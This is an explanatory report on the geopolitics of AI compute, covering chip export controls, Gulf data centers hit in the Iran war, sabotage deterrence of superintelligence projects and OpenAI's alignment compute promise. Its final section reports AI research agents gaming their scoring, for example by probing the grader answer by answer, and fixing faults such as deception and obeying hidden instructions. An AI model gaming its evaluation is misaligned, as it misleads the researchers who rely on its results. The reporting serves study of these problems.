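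Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some outside estimates were about four times higher. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had about 80 percent of an H100's peak speed, so the output came to at most

200,000 × 0.8 = 160,000 H100-equivalents

by Kessler's estimate, or 640,000 by the higher ones. The world's stock grew by about 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Huawei therefore supplied no more than 2 to 6 percent of the increase.

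The Chinese government has tried to secure customers for domestic chipmakers. In September 2025, its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering one of the chips Nvidia made for China. Later that year, the government reportedly barred foreign AI chips from new data centers built with state money. Chinese developers must therefore use slower hardware, but Huawei and its domestic competitors get steady orders and many users who report problems. Some of Nvidia's lost sales in China therefore result from Chinese policy, not American controls.

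### China's leverage in rare earths and gallium

China has also used its own chokepoints. In 2023 it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and in 2024 it banned their export to the United States. The price of gallium outside China then rose sharply, according to Akimitsu. China suspended the ban in November 2025 under a trade truce.

Rare earths, which are used in the strong magnets in motors, wind turbines and weapons, gave China more leverage. In April 2025 China began to require export licenses for several of them, and some car factories abroad ran out of magnets and stopped production. When the United States allowed H20 sales again that July, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to negotiations over rare earths. If he was right, China's restrictions on rare earths helped it get American chip controls loosened.

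Magnets made without rare earths are about a tenth as strong, and recyclers recover less than 5 percent of old magnets. Manufacturers can, however, use less. The US Department of Energy estimates that if prices doubled, the content of the scarcest rare earths in certain magnets would fall by about 43 percent.

China's position depends more on its refineries than on its mineral deposits. It refines 90 percent of the world's rare earths but has only 52 percent of the reserves, while Brazil has another 25 percent. Other countries could build refineries, but a Chinese competitor could then cut prices until the private companies running them failed. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Guaranteed prices or subsidies could solve this problem, though a new mine can take a decade or more to go from discovery to production.

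Minerals are also much easier to store than computing power. The world produced only about 909 tonnes of gallium in 2025, which would fit in a small apartment. A government could stockpile several years of its country's supply, which would greatly weaken a future ban. China cannot protect itself from chip controls in the same way, because stored chips go out of date.

### Why cheap power cannot replace missing chips

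China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, which produced 4,430 terawatt-hours in 2025. Whether that helps in AI depends on which input is scarcer. A country's computing power is the smaller of two quantities:

number of chips × speed of each chip

and

power supply × computation per watt

More electricity raises total computing power only if electricity is the limiting factor. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes the same pattern in a qualitative model, in which a country's AI capacity grows until chips, electricity, water or skilled staff run short.

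A country with cheap electricity can use inefficient chips without adding much to the cost of computing. If a Chinese chip had 80 percent of an H100's speed and drew 2 kilowatts, including cooling, a million H100-equivalents would need 2.5 GW. Hardware like that at Stargate Abilene would need about 0.83 GW, a third as much. At 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the more efficient site would cost about $550 million a year. The Chinese site's bill would be the same at 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 5 cents it would be $1.1 billion, and the extra $550 million would be about 8 percent of the $7.1 billion that 0.83 GW of computing costs a year in Epoch AI's model.

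Now suppose China wanted to match the American stock of January 2026, about 11 million H100-equivalents. It would need 14 million of these chips, which would draw

14 million × 2 kW = 28 GW

and use about 245 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 2.3 percent of China's electricity. At Huawei's 2025 output, however, making the chips would take between 17 and 70 years. Output will grow, but in this example China could find the power for all 14 million chips long before it could make them.

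Free electricity would not change the result. New Street Research, an investment firm cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, estimates that chips and servers lose about seven times as much value each year as they cost to power. An owner who paid nothing for electricity could therefore buy at most one-seventh more hardware, provided a supplier would sell it.

China's electricity would matter far more if its chip production caught up. American developers already wait years for grid connections, so if China had enough chips, it could probably start using them sooner. Controls on chipmaking machines are therefore at least as important to the American position as controls on the chips themselves.

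### Do the controls preserve a lead or help build a rival?

Supporters of the controls can point out that Chinese companies have smuggled American chips and rented them abroad, which would make little sense if Huawei's chips were plentiful and good enough. The United States also has a much larger share of the world's computing power than China, and Introl argues that the controls have widened the gap. That is hard to prove because American companies were also spending far more, but China's low output of advanced chips makes it likely. Some supporters value the lead mainly because it gives American developers time they could spend on safety.

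Critics argue that export controls push a country to do without imports. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyze companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to the chip controls by increasing domestic research and development. Most Western firms reported that they had complied with American demands to sell less to China. This is good evidence that the controls changed companies' behavior, but it does not show that the additional research produced working chips. China had also been subsidizing its chip industry for years before 2022.

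The model of Clayton and colleagues shows what self-sufficiency would do to American leverage. Let m be the share of a country's chip budget that it spends on foreign chips. With their values for goods, a cutoff multiplies the country's overall price of chips by

(1 − m + m × (1 − ω)^0.4)^(−1/2)

If a country spends 90 percent of its chip budget abroad and a cutoff covers 95 percent of that, the chips it uses become 64 percent more expensive. If it spends half its budget on its own chips, the increase is only 24 percent. Controls that push China toward its own chips therefore reduce what the United States can later demand in return for access.

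The argument about self-sufficiency is stronger against using chips as a bargaining tool than against using the controls to slow China down. A domestic industry that covers 10 percent of China's needs might let China refuse an American demand, but it would still leave the country with a small fraction of the computing power it wants.

The controls cost American companies money, but the total is hard to measure. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 for H20 chips and orders it could no longer use. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the November 2026 rule, though some of the losses will fall on foreign cloud companies. Castellano (2026) argues in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* that the controls are giving Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, a market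 that subsidies alone could not.

That market is worth $70 billion to Chinese companies only if they can make enough chips to serve it. While AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell most of the chips that China would have bought to someone else. Nvidia therefore probably lost little revenue in 2026, apart from sales of chips designed only for China. It would lose much more in a glut, when it would need every customer and Chinese chipmakers would have improved in the meantime.

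The critics' best evidence is the quality of Chinese models. Gupta and Reddie point out that Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek's R1 were state-of-the-art models trained on chips the rules allowed. According to Akimitsu, Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 frontier models counted in 2025, while American ones released 68. Chinese models that anyone can download accounted for about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to many models. These figures are limited evidence, because a count of releases doesn't show how capable each model is and OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use. But they rule out the idea that restricting chips would keep China from making competitive models at all.

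Gupta and Reddie also doubt that limits on large-scale computing protect against military AI. Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, running on Nvidia hardware roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Chip controls aimed at large data centers would not stop a country from building such systems. They could still slow the development of models that need enormous training runs, or limit how many copies of a capable model a military or intelligence agency can run.

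SemiAnalysis expects the November rule to push Chinese developers toward training models at home and running them abroad. Training at home would make them rely more on Huawei's chips and smuggled ones, so Chinese models released in 2027 should provide better evidence of the controls' effect than those released in 2025. If the 2027 models fall further behind American ones, the controls are probably part of the reason. If they keep pace while China has a small share of the world's chips, better algorithms are making up for much of the missing hardware, and a lead in computing power matters less than its supporters believe.

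## Gulf data centers in diplomacy and war

The United States has kept AI chips from China but has offered them to the Gulf states in return for investment, electricity and a break with Chinese technology. When President Trump visited in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, nearly five times the size of the largest data center running in late 2026. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named part of the Abu Dhabi campus as a possible target.

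### What each side offered

The UAE got access to Nvidia's chips in return for agreeing to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centers of OpenAI's Stargate venture, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). The deal covered ties with China because Washington had earlier restricted technology exports to the UAE over its closeness to Beijing, according to The New Arab. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the Emirati investment in the United States and the new site in Abu Dhabi as two parts of one agreement.

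Developers could also move faster in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that, before the war, a typical large data center took 22 months to get power in the UAE, compared with 24 in the United States. Gulf governments can override the kind of local opposition that American developers faced in the November 2026 elections.

American companies kept a large role. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, is building the first part of the campus, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE. OpenAI and Oracle will operate it with Nvidia's GB300 systems and Cisco's security equipment, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) places the project under a framework that the two governments agreed on.

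The research firm TrendForce estimates that a GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, as Merit Street Media reports. If all the power goes to servers, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE has room for

200,000 kW / 140 kW × 72 = 103,000 chips

If each chip equals about 2.5 H100s, as the similar GB200 does, the total is roughly 257,000 H100-equivalents, well under 1 percent of the world's stock. The full 5 GW campus would hold about 2.6 million chips.

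The US government decides how fast those chips arrive. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. That would be enough to fill about 1 GW of data center capacity a year. The first licenses for Gulf companies were far smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each allotment is about a third of what Stargate UAE's first 200 MW needs. Small batches give the United States leverage, because it can refuse the next license if a buyer breaks the conditions.

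Gulf money was still flowing into American AI in late 2026. OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, and regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). But the UAE has not committed only to American projects, since its MGX fund is also backing a data center venture with France worth more than $30 billion.

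### What the Gulf had built by December 2026

Stargate UAE was not yet running in early December 2026. G42's data center company, Khazna, had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW and was starting to test their power, cooling and other equipment before normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Kamel (2025), in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, reported that the head of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund had expected this phase to be complete in the third quarter. The delay of a few months is small for a project that came under military threat halfway through. Khazna was also about to deliver a separate 100 MW data center in Ajman, a smaller emirate, according to Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*.

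Saudi Arabia has announced larger plans. Humain wants to build more than 6 GW and said in September that it was on schedule despite the war, according to the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). It was then seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Stargate UAE's cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 83 MW. Humain could use the investment to borrow several times as much, but most of the 6 GW still had no visible funding.

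Energy could also become a constraint, despite the region's reputation for having plenty. Running both programs at full power would take

(5 GW + 6 GW) × 8,760 hours = 96 terawatt-hours a year

The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, so two AI programs would need about 12 percent of that, not counting cooling. They have the gas to generate more, but they would need the same scarce turbines as everyone else. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also cite analysts who doubt that Gulf grids are reliable enough for data centers that need constant power.

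### What a host state gains

A government with data centers on its territory can tax their operators, inspect them, and require them to work with local companies and keep certain data in the country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a state can bargain more easily with a company that has sunk billions into local buildings than with one that serves it from another continent. Taxes would matter most in an economy like Restrepo's, in which nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. A country that hosted no compute would lose most of its taxes on wages and have little to tax instead.

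Local compute is also useful in a crisis, when a military that rents from abroad could lose access. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the finished Stargate UAE could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, also wants to sell AI services abroad, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

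The host does not control the supply of chips, which needs American licenses, or the models, which belong to their developers. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to see and act on what a system is doing. The UAE has legal authority over everything on its soil, but OpenAI and Oracle will run Stargate UAE, so the government's practical control is mostly over the land, the buildings and the power. It could stop the cluster within minutes or seize the chips, but if it seized them, it would have to run them without Nvidia's support, OpenAI's updates or replacements when they wore out.

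### How far the comparison with OPEC holds

The history of oil supports Phillips-Robins and colleagues' claim that a single-digit share of the world's AI infrastructure could be enough for leverage like OPEC's. In late 1973, Arab producers cut world oil output by about 7 percent, and its price roughly quadrupled.

The Gulf could reach that size. Epoch AI expects AI data centers to use more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030, so the Emirati and Saudi programs would make up about a tenth of the total if both were finished by then. That is far from certain, since only 200 MW of Stargate UAE has been built.

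Compute is easier to replace than oil, though. The world's stock of it is growing 2.6-fold a year, so new chips would make up for the loss of a tenth of it in about six weeks. The formula that Clayton and colleagues use for trade cutoffs implies that losing 10 percent of supply would raise the effective price of compute by only 2 percent if data centers were as easy to substitute for one another as most foreign goods are, and by 14 percent if they were as hard to replace as financial services. The higher figure is more plausible during a shortage, when other sites are already full. An increase of that size would do some damage, but far less than the 1973 oil shock.

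Cruzes notes that training is hard to move because it ties thousands of chips closely together, whereas an operator can copy inference to other sites. A host could therefore do the most damage by interrupting a large training run. Developers can limit the damage by saving copies of the partly trained model elsewhere, as long as they can find another cluster of the same size to resume training.

A shutdown would also cost the Gulf more than its customers. At the Carnegie model's price of nearly $2 million a month for each megawatt, switching off 5 GW would forgo up to $10 billion a month in revenue while the chips aged. The United States could respond by withholding new chips, and the Gulf states rely on it for military protection. So the threat is hardly credible in an ordinary dispute. Hosting data centers helps the UAE negotiate better taxes, access and prices. But the United States is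 the country whose position most resembles OPEC's, since it hosts most of the world's AI computing clusters and controls the supply of chips to many of the others.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran. Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, what Amazon first called "objects" hit one of its data centers in the UAE and started a fire, and the authorities cut the power. At least 60 cloud services were disrupted, according to Outlook Business' *AWS UAE Data Center Hit Amid Iran-Israel War, Regional Services Disrupted* (2026).

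The Express Tribune's *Amazon's AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by 'objects'* (2026) reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS) at first expected recovery to take at least a day. By the next day, AWS had confirmed that drones had directly hit two sites in the UAE and that another drone had damaged a site in Bahrain by landing nearby. Fortune (2026) quoted AWS describing structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting. AWS now expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

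Right after the drone attacks, the ride-hailing service Careem and the payment apps Alaan and Hubpay reported outages, and banks including Emirates NBD and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank had trouble with their contact centers or other services, according to EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs*.

Six months later, on September 15, AWS told customers that it could not recover anything stored only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three zones in the UAE, according to Markovic (2026) in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. The Bahrain region had gone completely offline in April, when a second zone failed. AWS said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027, so the outage there will probably last at least nine months. Most customers had moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying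 data they could still reach, Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

Cloud companies divide a region into zones with separate buildings and power so that one accident cannot stop them all. If each of three zones had a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, all three would fail in the same year only once in a million years. That estimate does not hold in war, because an enemy can choose to attack all three. AWS acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its design could withstand. Copies in another country saved customers' data.

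### Threats, insurance and a new plan for the campus

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public, but two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. Whoever chose the site may have valued the base's protection, but the choice placed two potential targets close together.

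Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated what the war could do to the value of a 100 MW site in the UAE:

| Scenario | Delay | Extra construction cost, excluding IT | Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | Value compared with an American site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | none | none | none | 3.5 percent higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10 percent | 0.5 percent | 1.7 percent lower |
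| Long war | 1 year | 20 percent | 1 percent | 7.8 percent lower |

The long war would move the UAE from first to sixth place among the ten countries in the model. About half of its loss comes from the one-year delay. Delays are likely because the war has disrupted ports such as Jebel Ali, and skilled workers may stay away or want hazard pay.

The insurance assumptions look low. By one estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. If that was a yearly premium, the rate was 5 percent, five times what the long-war scenario assumes. On $3 billion of coverage for 100 MW, the extra four percentage points would cost $120 million a year. Over the model's twelve years, that comes to about $1 billion in present value, or another tenth of the site's value. Such a rate probably wouldn't last twelve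 years, and two years of it would cost about $220 million.

Owners could also go without insurance, but the UAE's advantage was always small. A chance of about 3 percent that a strike would destroy an uninsured site soon after it opened would cancel that advantage.

By September, according to Reuters' sources, officials were planning to spread the later parts of the campus across the country instead of building them all on one 26-square-kilometer site. They were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, as well as mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The first phase would stay where it was, with some added protection. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review. Nobody has published the cost of the changes. The first phase has slipped by a few months, which is closer to the short-war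 scenario, but most of the campus has yet to be built.

### Deterring a superintelligence project by sabotage

A year before the strikes, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that the vulnerability of data centers could help keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They proposed that states deter a rival from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage its AI projects, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

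The argument is that a state that builds superintelligence might use it to develop weapons that overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, or might lose control of it and endanger every country. Either outcome threatens its rivals, so they have a strong reason to stop the project first. They are also able to, because frontier AI depends on large, visible data centers, a fragile chip supply chain and laboratories with weak security. A state that expects sabotage may therefore decide not to try to build superintelligence.

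Sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and end with the destruction of data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments agree in advance on escalation steps like these, build data centers far from cities and let rivals see enough of their projects to avoid panic. The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers such a standoff a possible default, but notes that it would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's work.

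### Would the threat work?

The comparison with nuclear deterrence breaks down over the cost of being attacked. Suppose that superintelligence is worth B to the state that builds it, that sabotage would cost that state C, and that its rivals have a probability s of stopping it in time. Trying is worthwhile if

(1 − s) × B > s × C

Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation deters a state, because a nuclear war would destroy the country. But Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues point out that a state that gives up its AI program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. If the added loss from being sabotaged is only a tenth of the gain from success, trying is worthwhile unless the rivals have more than a 91 percent chance of stopping the program.

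Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat is useful even against a state that presses on, because that state has to spend money and time on protection, which slows it down, and everyone else can take its refusal to negotiate as a warning. This is reasonable, but delaying a rival is a more modest aim than deterring it.

Detection is a harder problem. David Abecassis argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections and verification of chip locations could support earlier triggers for a response. They add that a trigger need not be exact, since the United States has never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no one has taken down its power grid. But a country may not notice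 that a rival's researchers have found a much better algorithm, as it would notice its power grid going down.

Bad intelligence could also lead a state to attack a project that was no threat. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but blame it on the race to superintelligence, which would make states nervous with or without their proposal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly agrees, finding that both a race and a sabotage standoff raise the risk of escalation. It predicts that the standoff would be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms keep changing what rivals have to watch. Still, a delay would give researchers more time to solve the technical problems.

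A state could also spread its data centers out or bury them. Hendrycks and Khoja think the largest are too big and hot to bury easily, and they expect a developer to lose its competitive position if it adopts any serious protection. Heat is a real obstacle because a gigawatt of chips gives off a gigawatt of heat wherever it is. Spreading data centers out is easier, and OpenAI and its partners are already building at seven Stargate sites in the United States for reasons unrelated to sabotage.

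### Evidence from the war

The strikes on Amazon support the premise that data centers are vulnerable. A regional power with no frontier AI of its own used drones to put part of the world's largest cloud company out of service for months. A drone damaged the site in Bahrain just by landing nearby, so precise hits were not needed.

The attacks are much weaker evidence that sabotage could stop an AI project. They mostly disrupted ordinary business services, and most customers carried on from other regions. A frontier developer with several large sites could also fall back on its other sites, at least for its models and data, though it would struggle to replace a gigawatt of chips. Most of those large sites are in the United States, where an attack would risk war with a nuclear power. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also said that it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, so Iran wasn't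 trying to prevent superintelligence.

Iran's threat against Stargate UAE is closer to what *Superintelligence Strategy* describes, and it did not stop construction. G42 finished the first two buildings within eight months of the video. This is only weak evidence against deterrence, because a 200 MW cluster for Emirati customers is not a bid for superintelligence and Iran had not tied its threat to any demand about AI. But the UAE's response complicates the proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, yet the UAE is considering dispersal, bunkers and missile defenses simply because it has a hostile neighbor. If other hosts do the same after 2026, data centers will become harder to sabotage whether or not anyone intends to build superintelligence in them.

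The war also bears on escalation. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared sabotage of AI projects to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Five months later the United States and Iran were at war, and Iran was firing at neighbors that hosted American forces. AI companies with data centers in third countries were among those harmed. This sequence is a poor precedent for the idea that states can use preventive attacks in small, controlled steps, although it doesn't prove that the earlier action caused the war.

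## OpenAI's promise of compute for alignment and what followed

Chips can be used for research into making AI safe as well as making it more capable. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment, which means making AI systems reliably act as their developers and society intend. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team at the center of that promise. According to people who knew the team's work, the team never received anything close to a fifth.

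### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team gave itself four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Training methods at the time relied on people to judge a model's answers, and OpenAI expected these methods to fail once people could no longer tell good answers from bad ones.

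The company said it would spend four years on the problem and devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to it. The words "to date" fixed the amount at a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. But the South China Morning Post described the promise as 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a fifth of a growing total. OpenAI also expected "many teams" to contribute, so it did not promise the whole amount to the Superalignment team.

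The announcement also did not explain how OpenAI would spread the compute over the four years. According to one source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

Even the most generous of these readings comes to a small amount by 2026 standards. OpenAI had 0.2 GW of compute in 2023 and about 1.9 GW in 2025, according to its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. If the 2023 figure is roughly right for July of that year, the promise came to

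20% × 0.2 GW = 0.04 GW

or about 2 percent of the 2025 total. The share of actual computing power is smaller still, because newer chips do more per watt. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's computing power grew about 16-fold over 2024 and 2025, to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Working backward from there gives these amounts:

| Reading of the promise | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Share of OpenAI's compute |
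|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the 2023 amount, every year | 22,000 | 1.3 percent |
| 5 percent of the 2023 amount, every year | 5,400 | 0.3 percent |
| 20 percent of whatever OpenAI has | 348,000 | 20 percent |

The figures in the first two rows could be too low, because "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The 0.2 GW figure probably excludes those chips.

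OpenAI has kept expanding since. In November 2026 it reserved 457 MW of AMD-based capacity for six years from one small cloud company, TensorWave (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). That contract alone is 11 times the 0.04 GW. In August OpenAI had leased a planned 10 GW campus (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). In July it had told investors to expect a compute bill of $856 billion, up from the $600 billion it gave them in February (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

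Renting 22,000 H100s at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour each would cost about $520 million a year, roughly 1 percent of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

### Refused requests and the end of the team

OpenAI divided its compute among teams every quarter and let researchers request extra "flex" capacity between allocations. Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that its budget never came near 20 percent and that senior managers routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OODA Loop summarizes a similar account from a team member, who said OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute.

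Kahn's sources disagree about when the shortage of chips began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win it a larger share of chips.

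Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute." OpenAI then told the about 25 people still on the team that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company. Goldman (2024) reported that their work would become part of broader research efforts. By August nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

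OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about how to control future ones. Kahn quotes nothing from their reply about the 20 percent.

The evidence that the team was short of compute is strong. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike said much the same under his own name, when departing staff risked losing their shares under OpenAI's exit agreements if they criticized the company. Whether OpenAI as a whole broke its promise is harder to establish. The four years run until July 2027, and the company could count alignment work by other teams. Outsiders can't check because OpenAI has not published an account of how much compute it used for alignment.

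### Why chips could do alignment research

The Superalignment team wanted so much compute because it planned to automate its own work by building an AI system about as good as a person at alignment research and running a great many copies of it.

When humans do the research, a safety budget goes mostly to salaries, and chips are needed only for experiments. The number of qualified people limits what the money can achieve. AI agents run on chips, so a company that uses them as researchers can expand its alignment research by assigning it more chips, and its safety budget becomes largely a share of the chips it has.

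In an April 2026 experiment at Anthropic, AI agents cost $22 an hour, including the models and the chips for their experiments. At that rate, $520 million a year would pay for about 24 million hours of work, as much as 12,000 people do in full-time jobs. The comparison is rough because an hour of an agent's time is worth less than an hour of a good researcher's on some problems, and the experiments used very small models.

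### What the agents achieved

The April experiment tackled a problem that the Superalignment team had worked on in 2023: how to train a strong model when the only teacher available is a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise AI smarter than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

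(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60 percent of the questions right, and the student would get 80 percent after training on correct answers, a method that brings the student to 75 percent scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction. The agents shared results on a forum and sent their answers to a separate server for scoring.

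Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on new kinds of tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. This was the only test of whether the methods were useful in practice, but it is a weak negative result because the researchers tried only one idea with a simple way of scoring answers.

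The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct and had the student choose it, ignoring the teacher. Some were supposed to train a model to judge whether code worked, but ran the code instead. Others found the right answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on but predicted none of these tricks.

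A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small, freely available models. The faults included deception, flattery of users, made-up claims and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, tested it for about half an hour on one H200 chip, saw the score and tried again.

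Several rules made cheating harder. The agents could not copy the behavior of a stronger model or see the test questions, and a method failed if it made the model significantly worse at general tasks. Each fault had three to five tests, and the score was the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third would get zero, instead of the 53 percent an ordinary average would give.

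Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For every fault, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still helped when Chen and colleagues applied them to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while the human proposals closed 20 percent. But Anthropic says the best agent method did only 20 percent better than the best human one.

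The work on all ten faults cost about $12,000, not counting the tests. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people, so five agents working for 48 hours on one fault cost about $960. Training for the 1,601 methods the agents tried across all ten faults took roughly 800 hours of chip time, or $2,200 at the H100 price.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours to fix the same faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It could choose only the training data, and its winning solution used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 percent in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is the most relevant result for OpenAI's original plan, in which each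 generation of AI helps align the next. But the score makes the agent look better than it should, because the agent was working to raise that particular score and the early version had already received some alignment training.

### Checking the work

Agents produce ideas much faster than people can check them. If a person paid $150 an hour spent half an hour on each of the 1,601 methods, the checking would cost about $120,000, ten times as much as the research. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from coming up with ideas to designing good tests.

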